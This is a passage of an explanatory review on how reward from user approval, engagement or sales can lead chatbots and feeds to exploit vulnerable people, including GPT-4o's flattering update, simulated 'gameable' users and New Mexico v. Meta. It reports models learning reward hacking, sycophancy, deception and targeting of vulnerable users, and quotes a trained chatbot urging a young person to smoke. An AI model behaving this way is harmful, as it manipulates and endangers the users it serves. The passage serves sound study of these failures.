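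These positions are compatible. Learning from real users' responses avoids the errors of a model that predicts them, but it does not help when people sincerely approve of something that harms them. OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 suggests that rewarding approval also causes problems outside simulations, though it is not evidence that a deployed chatbot singled out vulnerable users.

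Williams and colleagues predict that more powerful optimisers would manipulate people more effectively, but they did not test this directly and their study offers little evidence for it. They reason that the harm comes from imperfect feedback, so a better method, especially one that explores more widely, should find more of the reward this feedback offers. An earlier training method gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably, which fits the prediction but supports it only weakly.

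When they trained over conversations of up to ten steps, they found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. Training was unstable at that length, and they conclude that their method was not good enough at optimising over many steps. That is plausible, since a learner that fails to use a longer conversation has not really become more capable. But Carroll and colleagues found that planning ahead was more dangerous in simulated feeds, and these results don't show the same for chatbots.

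The models were also small by current standards. Harmful behaviour increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, as it had in Llama. But the researchers tuned the training less carefully for the Gemma models, so comparisons by size are unreliable. When Eshuijs and colleagues later trained models of different sizes, the larger ones exploited gameable users less in some settings and more in others.

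## Whether larger models exploit vulnerable users more or less

Eshuijs and colleagues have run the most direct test so far of whether more capable models do more harm to gameable users. They trained 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in adapted versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings from Williams and colleagues. Half the simulated users in each setting were gameable. A language model rated each reply from the user's point of view, and the researchers repeated every run with three random seeds.

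In the therapy setting, the chatbot received notes describing gameable users as insecure and easily persuaded. In the other two settings, it received only the user's message. Gameable users in the advice setting had nearly made up their minds and wanted approval. A trained chatbot told one, a 23-year-old aspiring model thinking of smoking to stay thin, that "you'd be a fool not to try". But a stressed new parent who asked for healthier options after a friend suggested smoking got relaxation techniques. In the politics setting, gameable users had fixed views and wanted the chatbot to share them.

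### Measuring the difference in harm

A second language model scored every reply from 1 to 10 for harmful exploitation. In therapy and advice, the score reflected how strongly the reply encouraged the risky behaviour. In politics, it reflected how far the reply sided with the user. The main measure is

$$\text{gap}(t)=H_{\text{gameable}}(t)-H_{\text{other}}(t),$$

where $H$ is a group's average score at training step $t$. A chatbot that averages 6 for gameable users and 2 for the others has a gap of 4. For each model, the researchers used the largest gap that it reached during training. They modelled the measure on fairness research, which often judges a system by comparing its results for two groups.

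The gap measures targeting, not absolute harm, so a chatbot that encouraged everybody to smoke would have a gap of zero. The scores look fairly reliable. Three of the researchers rated 150 replies without knowing which model had written them, and the scoring model's ratings matched theirs about as closely as theirs matched each other's. The scoring model rated advice replies as less harmful than the researchers did, but an error that affects both groups equally doesn't change the gap.

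### Opposite trends in similar settings

| Setting | Size and gap | Size and highest reward | Variation in reward explained by harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.84 | +0.36 | 5% |
| Advice | +0.81 | +0.69 | 29% |
| Politics | +0.72 | +0.72 | 65% |

The first two columns of figures are rank correlations across the 11 models. A correlation of +1 between size and gap would mean that ranking the models by size and by gap gives the same order, and −1 would mean that it gives opposite orders. By this measure, larger models targeted gameable users less in therapy and more in the other two settings. The correlations had the same signs when a score for general ability replaced size (−0.63, +0.90 and +0.76).

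The therapy result is encouraging, but the claim about capability concerns learners that are better at earning reward, and model size was only weakly related to reward in therapy. Within each model family, the model that earned the most reward from gameable users also had the most harmful highest-rated replies. So even in therapy, earning more reward went along with somewhat more exploitation. The larger models mostly avoided this exploitation because they could earn high ratings in safer ways.

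The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in reward that the harm score alone accounts for in replies to gameable users. In therapy that share was tiny, which suggests why safer ways to earn high ratings were available. Asking the user questions raised the ratings, while cautious phrases and refusals lowered them, so a chatbot could please a gameable user by being engaged and not preachy. In politics, the rating depended mostly on agreement. Eshuijs and colleagues caution that the therapy figure may be low simply because the models produced few very harmful replies there.

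The medium-sized Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, didn't fit the trend. Its gap didn't grow during the first half of therapy training, so a developer who stopped checking at that point would have judged the model safe. In the second half, the gap rose sharply and exceeded those of the two smaller Qwen models.

The political result is the least secure of the three. When one model is left out, the correlation between model size and the gap is between 0.12 and 0.56, depending on the model. Even the highest of these is below the 0.72 for all 11 models, which is hard to explain unless the 0.72 was calculated differently. The political setting is also the least relevant to vulnerability, because someone with fixed opinions isn't necessarily easy to harm. The advice setting is more relevant, since its gameable users include a 22-year-old with a family history of addiction who wonders whether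 to start drinking to fit in at work.

### Turning the advice setting into the therapy setting

In both the therapy and advice settings, a person considers doing something harmful and a chatbot responds. To find out why model size had opposite effects in the two settings, Eshuijs and colleagues made three cumulative changes to the advice setting to make it more like therapy.

They first told the chatbot that it was a therapist, which alone removed the positive correlation between model size and the gap. They then added notes describing the gameable users as vulnerable and easily swayed. This moved the correlation slightly further towards the therapy result, though the estimates varied widely. Finally, they used the same writing style for both groups' messages, so that only the notes distinguished the groups, and the correlation came close to the therapy result.

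They think larger models respond better to explicit warnings, such as a therapist's role or a note that someone is vulnerable, and become more careful. Larger models are also better at detecting subtle cues, such as an approval-seeking tone, and training can teach them to exploit these cues. Williams and colleagues had earlier suspected a similar effect of explicit warnings, namely that calling users gullible had made their chatbot more cautious.

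Studies of larger models without reinforcement learning offer some support for both parts of this explanation. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, with 27, 31 and 753 billion parameters, on 97 questions from an eating-disorder forum. Explicit signs that the user had an eating disorder raised all three models' safety scores, by 10 to 14 percentage points. But the models often missed the hints that many questions contained, such as a drastic weight goal. High-risk answers were about twice as common when the models saw only the question as when they also saw a user profile.

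Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested 13 models on questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. Wording that implied a child was speaking improved every model's answers, modestly for the smaller Llama models and much more for several larger models. Stating the child's age improved them further. The ability to recognize a child benefited the child in this test because nothing rewarded exploitation. The advice experiment suggests that a bad reward could lead a model to use the same ability to exploit the user.

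The three steps don't rule out every other explanation. When the researchers made the chatbot a therapist, they also rewrote the instructions for the model that rated its replies, so the reward changed along with the role. They didn't test the later changes on their own, so we don't know whether notes about vulnerability would have been enough without the therapist's role. Therapy users also have ongoing problems, whereas advice users are considering something for the first time. This remaining difference probably matters less, because the final version came close to the therapy result without changing it.

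### Where the protection came from

Larger chat models might resist exploitation because of their size or their safety training. Eshuijs and colleagues tested this with two base models of about 7 billion parameters, one from the Llama 2 family and one from Qwen1.5. Base models have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained to be well-behaved chatbots. Under the same therapy reward, both base models developed large gaps, comparable to those of the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. The researchers therefore attribute the protection to safety training rather than size.

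The comparison shows that 7 billion parameters aren't enough to protect gameable users without further training. But developers had also trained the smallest chat models to be safe, and those models still exploited gameable users. Safety training may hold up under pressure only in models above a certain size, or the smaller models may have had weaker training. The two versions also differ in more than safety. Chat training teaches a model to follow instructions in general, including an instruction to act as a therapist, which may account for some of the protection.

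Other work also suggests that training matters more than raw ability. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compares how models behave when a prompt names someone's demographic group and when they must infer it from a puzzle. The difference was smaller in models with more alignment training, but puzzle-solving skill did not predict its size. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that larger Qwen models resisted sycophancy more strongly. But two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models from different generations scored 13.1 and 6.4 on its measure of resistance, and the better one nearly matched a 7-billion-parameter model from an older generation.

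### Learning only from its own answers

Safety training can act as a buffer during reinforcement learning because the model learns from answers that it writes itself. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which in their runs generated five replies to each message and compared them with one another. Each reply $i$ receives an advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is its rating and $\text{sd}$ is the standard deviation of the five ratings. Training makes replies with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

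Suppose a man asks whether he should have a drink before work. Four cautious replies are each rated 4, and one encouraging reply is rated 8. The encouraging reply has an advantage of +2 and the others −0.5, so the model becomes more encouraging. If all five replies are cautious, training can only reinforce the most pleasant cautious reply. Each run included about 1,500 replies to gameable users. If these starting rates held, a model that encourages harm in 0.1% of replies would do so once or twice in a run, while a model that does so in 5% of replies would do so about 75 times.

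The KTO procedure in the earlier study made rare harmful replies more likely to enter the training data. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that training a model on text it did not write would bypass the buffer altogether. They infer this from how such methods work and did not run the training.

A separate experiment supports the basic mechanism. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems, with another language model as the only judge. The judges sometimes accepted worthless answers, such as a lone bracket. For each type of worthless answer, the researchers calculated its exposure before training,

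$$\text{exposure}=N\,p\,q,$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $p$ is how often the model produces that type, and $q$ is how often the judge accepts it. In all 12 main runs where the model began exploiting the judge, the type with the highest exposure took off first. In the main runs, no type with an exposure below 1.92 took off within 300 steps. In three additional runs, a type that started between 0.89 and 1.46 did take off, but only after another type had done so first.

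The researchers saw exploitation only after raising $p$ artificially. The original model produced worthless answers of these types only 19 times in 174,760 attempts, and control runs without the artificial increase showed no exploitation. However, lower exposure mostly delayed exploitation, and each halving of exposure roughly doubled the time before it began. Rare harmful replies have far more chances to appear when a company retrains its chatbot for months than in a run of 300 steps.

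The buffer also works better when a harmless reply can score as well as a harmful one. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that when several policies solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own answers tends to reach the one closest to the original model. For a safety-trained chatbot, that policy will usually be harmless. This would help in the therapy setting, where pleasant questions got good ratings, but much less in the political setting, where little except agreement did.

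Training a model on its own answers also doesn't protect anyone if the model already behaves badly. *TAP* (2026) studies agents that carry out tasks for users. Acting immediately is usually harmless and earns more reward than checking first, but it causes harm in about 10% of cases. The agents already acted immediately most of the time, and during GRPO training they gradually stopped checking and became less safe.

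*It's Just a Small Weapon* reports that extra training on written rules can delay harmful behavior without preventing it. The researchers gave a model with 20 billion parameters extra training on a set of rules, including one against helping people cause serious harm, then rewarded it for answering disguised harmful requests. After 60 steps it gave harmful answers to 60% of them, compared with 82% for the same model without the extra training, but by 120 steps the two rates were about the same. Extra training that left out the rule against harm delayed the change by about as much, so the delay didn't depend on that rule.

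### Why most safety benchmarks failed to predict the harm

To see whether developers could identify at-risk models before training, Eshuijs and colleagues compared each model's scores on seven safety measures with its later gap. The measures covered areas such as social bias, sycophancy and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Only sycophancy strongly predicted the gap, and only in the advice setting, where less sycophantic models had smaller gaps (a correlation of −0.87). It had almost no predictive value in the therapy setting.

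Models that scored as safer on a discrimination test had smaller gaps in therapy (−0.64) but larger ones in politics (+0.65). Seven measures across three settings make 21 comparisons, so about one would look statistically significant by chance.

The sycophancy test probably worked for advice because it measures much the same behaviour that the advice reward encourages: working out what the user wants to hear and saying it. The other tests measure different failures. They are also run before reinforcement learning, when the problem may not be visible. The Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all began therapy training with a gap of zero, and the 4-billion model diverged from the other two only later.

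The probabilities that models assigned to replies before training didn't help predict exploitation either. Within model families, more capable models generally assigned harmful replies a lower probability relative to safe ones, even in the settings where they went on to exploit gameable users more. The researchers conclude that developers have to run the training in the setting that concerns them, since none of the study's earlier measurements could replace it.

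### Larger models and other conditions

The experiment only tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, dating from 2023 and 2024, so extending either trend to the much larger models companies now deploy would be a guess. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) collects earlier findings on size and safety and finds trends in both directions, sometimes within one model family. Canale also measured how much corrective training Qwen2.5 models need as they grow from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For sycophancy, the results were inconclusive on whether the amount of training needed grows more slowly than model size.

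The training algorithm could also matter. In the refusal-phrase test by Yao and colleagues, GRPO resisted reward hacking far better than DAPO and RLOO at 2 billion parameters, but no better than DAPO at 8 billion. A company using a different algorithm from Eshuijs and colleagues might therefore see more exploitation than they did, and a different relationship between exploitation and model size.

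The simulated ratings are less reliable than the harm scores. When Eshuijs and colleagues asked a second language model to rate the same replies as the user would, its rating was within one point of the first model's only 12% of the time. The two models agreed moderately on which replies were better, but chatbots trained with other simulated users might still have learned to behave differently. *SimAI* (2026), which simulates vulnerable people in long conversations, recommends checking such findings against experts playing the same roles and, where it is ethical, against real conversations.

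Real services would also have a much smaller share of gameable users than the experiment's half. As in the earlier example of the lender, a chatbot would then have to identify them much more accurately before exploiting them increases its overall reward. If larger models are better at reading subtle cues, size could matter more in a realistic population than it did here, because small models would fail to find the few gameable users. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have tested this or published a replication or larger version of the experiment. Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle at the original scale, where runs took between 15 and 40 minutes on average.

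## Rewarding approval, engagement and sales

Companies seldom publish the rewards they train on, and few report results separately for users who were already struggling. For a handful of products, though, company statements, experiments and court records are detailed enough to check what the reward was, who was harmed, and whether better optimisation caused the harm.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

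On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes had each looked useful individually but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

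Suppose, for example, that the main signal takes 3 points off a flattering reply and a new thumbs-up signal adds 2. If both count equally, the reply loses 1 point overall. If the company doubles the weight on thumbs-ups, the reply gains 1 point, and training makes flattery more common. If the two signals had been nearly balanced, a much smaller increase in weight would have been enough.

OpenAI's checks missed the problem. The new version did well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and trusted the users' verdict. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback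 and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This was a careless case, since OpenAI moved to change the reward once it learned of the harm.

The reward changed in this episode, so it doesn't show that a stronger learner does more harm with the same reward. Only the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, a form of better observation, bears on capability. OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

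Neither account estimates how many people the update hurt, or who they were. The small trial could hardly have revealed the harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven people in the first group and 15 in each of the others, too few to affect an average rating. The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that, across more than 800 million weekly users, the same percentages come to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. These figures count people in possible distress but don't show that ChatGPT caused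 it.

According to the October announcement, OpenAI tried to fix the problem by working with more than 170 clinicians to define good and bad replies to people in distress, then retraining its newer model, GPT-5, accordingly. It estimated that the retrained model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards than the August version did. Clinicians found that it gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A more capable model therefore treated vulnerable users better, but OpenAI had also changed what it trained the model to do. In a later post, OpenAI describes using context from earlier in a conversation to respond more carefully, whereas chatbots in the simulated therapy and advice settings used similar clues to identify users to exploit.

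### Why flattery earns good ratings

Experiments with people suggest that the trial users' approval was not due to chance. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 widely used models and found that they affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. One test used 2,000 online forum posts whose writers had been judged by readers to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases, on average.

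The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In the first, people read about a dispute and saw either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic version were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But they rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

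A company that trained on such ratings would be rewarding the behaviour that caused the harm. Some of the harm would also fall on people who never use the chatbot, such as the friend who doesn't get an apology. That friend can't rate the chatbot's responses, so the reward would leave them out, just as the support company's reward left out the carers.

These results suggest that the risk isn't limited to vulnerable people. The effects barely changed when Cheng and colleagues accounted for participants' demographics, personality and attitudes to AI. But the researchers chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing anyone, so the experiments are weak evidence about people in a crisis.

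Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) looked for slower effects in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral one, but they didn't spend significantly less time with others. The difference in satisfaction is small, and a comparison between two chatbots doesn't by itself show that the sycophantic one left people worse off than having no chatbot.

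In another of their studies, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which. The 54.6% who preferred the sycophantic one were more likely than those who preferred another to say that their chosen chatbot understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

That majority suggests that flattery, unlike the lender's bad loans, may be rewarded even without targeting. If most people like flattery about as much as the rest dislike it, a chatbot can get more reward by flattering everyone, and other users' ratings no longer protect the vulnerable ones. It then matters whether the same flattery harms some people more than others.

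Users report both help and harm from chatbots' affirming replies. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. People dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming replies, and some found them helpful. Others described becoming dependent on the chatbot's approval. One user with anxiety wrote that ChatGPT kept the worry going by supplying illness statistics on request, without question. Because people choose whether to post, these accounts can't establish whether help or harm is more common.

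### Companion chatbots

Dependence is a particular concern with companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) note in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that the developers of XiaoIce, a companion with millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement. The paper describes how rewarding engagement could lead to harmful traits, including relationships with no natural end. But it presents these links as hypotheses for others to test, so it does not show that XiaoIce's reward harmed users.

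Studies of harm lack information about training rewards. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions, who described unsolicited sexual content, emotional dependence and distress when a company changed their companion. The participants used many different products, and interviews with users cannot show what each company rewarded in training.

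Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, go further and attribute such harms to systems optimising the objectives they were given. Their evidence includes an earlier analysis of chat logs from users who had suffered bad outcomes, in which more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. Because the analysis included only these users, it can't show whether sycophancy was more common among them than among other users. It also can't show whether the sycophancy came from a reward for engagement, a reward for approval or something else in training.

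### Sales, votes and engagement in simulated markets

To find out what optimisation contributes, researchers need to compare the same model before and after training on a known reward. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this for sales, election campaigns and social media, using simulated audiences. They started with two 8-billion-parameter models, from the Qwen and Llama families. In the sales setting, a model wrote competing pitches for an electronics product, and 20 simulated customers with different personalities chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the more popular pitch. In the other two settings, the models wrote campaign messages for real politicians and social media posts about news articles. A separate language model checked for false claims and other harmful content.

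El and Zou report that a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

The 6.3% rise in sales means that the trained model won 56.3% of contests against its untrained version, where 50% would be a tie. The sales gain and the increase in deception come from different training methods, and the gain in votes comes from a different model than the figures for disinformation and populism. The table below groups the results by model, for the training method in which the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

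| Setting | Model | Contests won against untrained version | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Votes | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Votes | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Engagement | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Engagement | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six rows, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. But the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about one extra misleading pitch in 300. Llama's social media posts became more popular but less misleading, while Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading without selling noticeably better. Deception may therefore have been a side effect of a more persuasive style rather than what won customers over.

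Whether this counts as reinforcement learning depends on how strictly one uses the term. In the simpler of the two methods, the model learns to imitate the winning messages, which is ordinary supervised learning. But the audience's choice determines which messages it imitates, much as a reward would. Basic reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r\,\nabla\log\pi(m\mid a)\right],$$

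where $m$ is a message about product $a$, $\pi(m\mid a)$ is the probability that the model writes it, and $r$ is its reward. If the winning message gets a reward of 1 and the losing one gets 0, only the winner contributes, and the first update is the same as for imitation. The methods then diverge. A reinforcement learner would write new messages, collect new choices and repeat, whereas El and Zou trained once on a fixed set of winners. Their experiment is a close relative of reinforcement learning, with less chance for small advantages to build up than in the repeated rounds that Williams and colleagues used.

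Of the commercial studies, this one is the best evidence that optimisation can cause the damage, because the reward stayed fixed while the model trained on it. It offers no evidence about vulnerable groups. Every simulated customer saw the same pitches, so the model could not target anyone, and the study counted misleading messages rather than customers' losses. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so the gain in persuasiveness carried over to them, but the study did not measure whether they would have regretted the purchase.

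### Engagement-driven feeds and teenagers

The most detailed public record of a commercial reward affecting a vulnerable group comes from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set penalties of $375 million. In August, the judge concluded that Meta's platforms were a substantial contributing factor in the state's youth mental health crisis (First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026).

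Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on social media algorithms, testified that Meta's recommendation algorithms maximise engagement for all users, including teenagers. According to an internal presentation from June 2023, "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". Narayanan described algorithms that predict what each user is most likely to engage with. Companies can build such algorithms with or without reinforcement learning.

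In 2020, Meta's own researchers described teenagers as very vulnerable because the part of the brain that restrains impulses was still developing. In a 2022 presentation, they reported that 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used it at times when most people would be asleep. In a 2023 presentation, they reported that the youngest users were the most likely to feel that the app interfered with their lives.

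The judge found that Meta knowingly designed its platforms to maximise engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers. If that is right, the case was deliberate in the sense used here, since the company understood the harm and kept the reward. Some teenagers also used Facebook very heavily, with the top 1% in New Mexico spending at least 290 minutes a day on it. Tech Policy Press' *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* argues that the average user is a misleading guide because the most severe harms are concentrated among a few people.

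A second group of children was harmed through other people's engagement. When adults followed children's accounts, the algorithms recommended more such accounts to them. According to an internal document from 2019, 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who seek out children to abuse, belonged to teenagers. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that a product that is very good at connecting people with their interests will also be good at this when the interest is in children. His testimony explains how greater capability could make an unfair reward more dangerous, but it doesn't compare a weaker recommender with a stronger one.

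The court's evidence on causes doesn't include such a comparison either. Zachary Ward, an expert witness for the state, used a 2023 survey of New Mexico's young people to estimate that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. Those children made up 21% of all who had a mental health concern. Ward adjusted for other influences that the survey recorded, but unrecorded ones could still distort the result. His estimates also cover all social media, not just Meta's platforms.

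Meta's experts testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. The judge found their approach too restrictive, given the rest of the evidence. A court can hold a company responsible for contributing substantially to a harm that has several causes, even if the people affected were already unusually fragile. That standard makes sense for assigning responsibility, but it doesn't separate the effect of the algorithms from that of notifications, visible like counts or endless feeds. Those features could harm teenagers even if the algorithms never improved.

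MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge in California upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube for harming a young woman's health through addictive design. This case raises the same difficulty because the verdict concerns one person and the design of whole services.

The New Mexico judge also found that Meta's platforms are valuable to many people, and that social media can help members of marginalised groups find support they lack elsewhere. A feed that rewards engagement might therefore leave some vulnerable teenagers better off and others much worse off. Narayanan testified that an algorithm gets better over time at whatever it optimises, and that Meta could choose other goals, such as education, well-being or what users say they value.

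The court ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment. But the New Mexico radio station KANW (2026) reported that the judge repeatedly cited federal law and the right to free speech as reasons he could not order changes to the algorithm. The ruling therefore won't produce the before-and-after comparison that could show how much of the harm comes from rewarding engagement.

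## Fairness methods that change what is rewarded

A company that is willing to change its reward can keep a separate score for each group instead of a single total. It then needs a welfare function, a formula that combines the groups' outcomes into one number for the learner to maximise. If the outcomes are $v_1,\dots,v_n$, the simplest choice is the plain sum:

$$W_{\text{sum}}=v_1+v_2+\dots+v_n.$$

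Max-min counts only the group that is doing worst:

$$W_{\min}=\min(v_1,\dots,v_n).$$

The generalised Gini function lies between these two. It sorts the outcomes from worst to best, $v_{(1)}\le\dots\le v_{(n)}$, and gives the worst outcome the largest weight:

$$W_{\text{Gini}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,v_{(i)},\qquad w_1>w_2>\dots>w_n>0.$$

With a weight of 2/3 on the worse outcome and 1/3 on the better one, outcomes of 9 and 3 score 5, while outcomes of 7 and 5 score 5.67, although both pairs add up to 12. The weights depend on rank, so a group that overtakes another loses its extra weight. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that economists devised the function to measure income inequality.

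In *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) set three conditions for a fair solution. No other solution should make one group better off without hurting another. Groups with the same characteristics should get the same treatment. Moving some benefit from a better-off group to a worse-off one should count as an improvement, if the amount is smaller than the gap between them. The Gini function satisfies all three conditions. The plain sum fails the third, because a transfer leaves the total unchanged. Max-min fails the first, because it gives (3, 3) and (3, 9) the same score, so a learner trained on it could reduce the better-off group's benefit from 9 to 3 without losing any reward.

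In the earlier support company example, the Gini function can also favor solving 4 problems for each group over solving 10 for only one, which no fixed group weights could do. With a weight of 2/3 on whichever group is worse off and 1/3 on the other, the equal policy scores 4 and each unequal policy scores 3.33.

### Fair objectives in the two-group example

The table below shows the results of full optimisation under different welfare functions in the earlier two-group example, where both groups start at 3 and group B takes more resources to serve.

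| Welfare function | A | B | Total | Change for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 8.94 | 2.24 | 11.18 | −0.76 |
| Gini, weights 0.55 and 0.45 | 8.53 | 2.61 | 11.14 | −0.39 |
| Gini, weights 2/3 and 1/3 | 7.07 | 3.54 | 10.61 | +0.54 |
| Max-min | 4.47 | 4.47 | 8.94 | +1.47 |

Under the last two functions, both groups end up better off than they started. A learner that moves in a straight line toward the 2/3 Gini optimum but stops halfway reaches (5.04, 3.27). One that reaches the optimum gives both groups twice the gain, so capability magnifies the effects of a fair objective as well as those of an unfair one.

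The Gini function in the second row also meets all three fairness conditions, but B still suffers absolute harm. In this example, B gains only if the worst-off group's weight is above 60%, and from 80% upwards the result is the same as under max-min. A company that adopts a recognised fairness formula therefore still has to check whether anyone loses.

The learner's path also matters. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, a learner that always moves in the fastest-rising direction first raises both groups to 4.47. It then lets B fall to 3.54 in exchange for a larger gain for A. B never falls below its starting point, but it would have been better off if the learner had stopped earlier.

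*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends another option, Nash welfare, which multiplies the groups' outcomes. In this example it also leads to (7.07, 3.54). The product is zero if any group gets nothing, which protects small groups, but it is unreliable when outcomes can be negative. For example, if two groups of gamblers both lost money, multiplying their losses would give a positive score.

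### Why the usual training equations fail

Most reinforcement learning methods rely on a one-step-ahead equation, known as the Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_a\big[r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value of being in situation $s$, and $s'$ is the situation that follows action $a$. If chance affects what follows, the equation uses an average. The learner can pick its next action by adding the immediate reward to a stored estimate of later rewards. This works because rewards add up over time. Welfare doesn't add up in the same way, since the worst-off group today may not be the worst-off group over the whole year.

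*On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the equation fails badly. Suppose a company can give one hour of expert help each day to either group A or group B, and wants to maximise the lower of the two groups' long-run benefits. The best policy is to toss a coin each day. A standard planning method might start with a plan that always helps A. Because that plan already provides for A in the future, the method's calculation favours helping B now, and the plan changes to always helping B. The next step reverses the change. If future rewards count for enough ($\gamma\ge 1/2$), the method alternates between the two plans forever.

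Siddique and colleagues prove that some best policy depends only on the current situation, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but it may have to choose at random. Which policy is best may also depend on where the process began. For example, if A starts with an advantage, the company should help B more than half the time.

They train such policies by adapting existing algorithms. In the more direct version, the learner estimates every group's average outcome under its current policy and ranks the groups. It then works out how a small change to the policy would affect each group, and adjusts the policy in the direction

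$$\sum_i w_{\text{rank}(i)}\,\nabla v_i.$$

The worst-off group has the most influence on each adjustment, and the learner ranks the groups again before the next one.

Siddique and colleagues tested this in simulations of traffic lights, a data centre shared by 16 computers, and a conservation programme for sea otters and the abalone they eat. Each rank had half the weight of the one below it, so the worst-off computer in the data centre received about half of the total weight. The adapted algorithms produced more even outcomes than the originals in all three simulations. Their average outcomes were somewhat worse in the conservation and traffic simulations, but Siddique and colleagues describe this loss as limited.

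### Fair on average or fair every time

The daily coin toss gives each group half the help on average, although one group gets nothing on any given day. Siddique and colleagues apply the welfare function to average outcomes, so they would count the coin as fair. Calculating welfare separately for each day and then averaging would instead give the coin a score of zero under max-min.

The first approach suits customers who come back every week, while the second makes more sense when people get only one chance, such as a single slot for urgent surgery. The choice also affects how hard the problem is to solve. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Tian and Peng (2022) prove that maximising expected Nash welfare, the second approach, is computationally intractable even approximately, and even in worlds small enough to write out as a table. Their learning method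 did better than weighted sums in their experiments.

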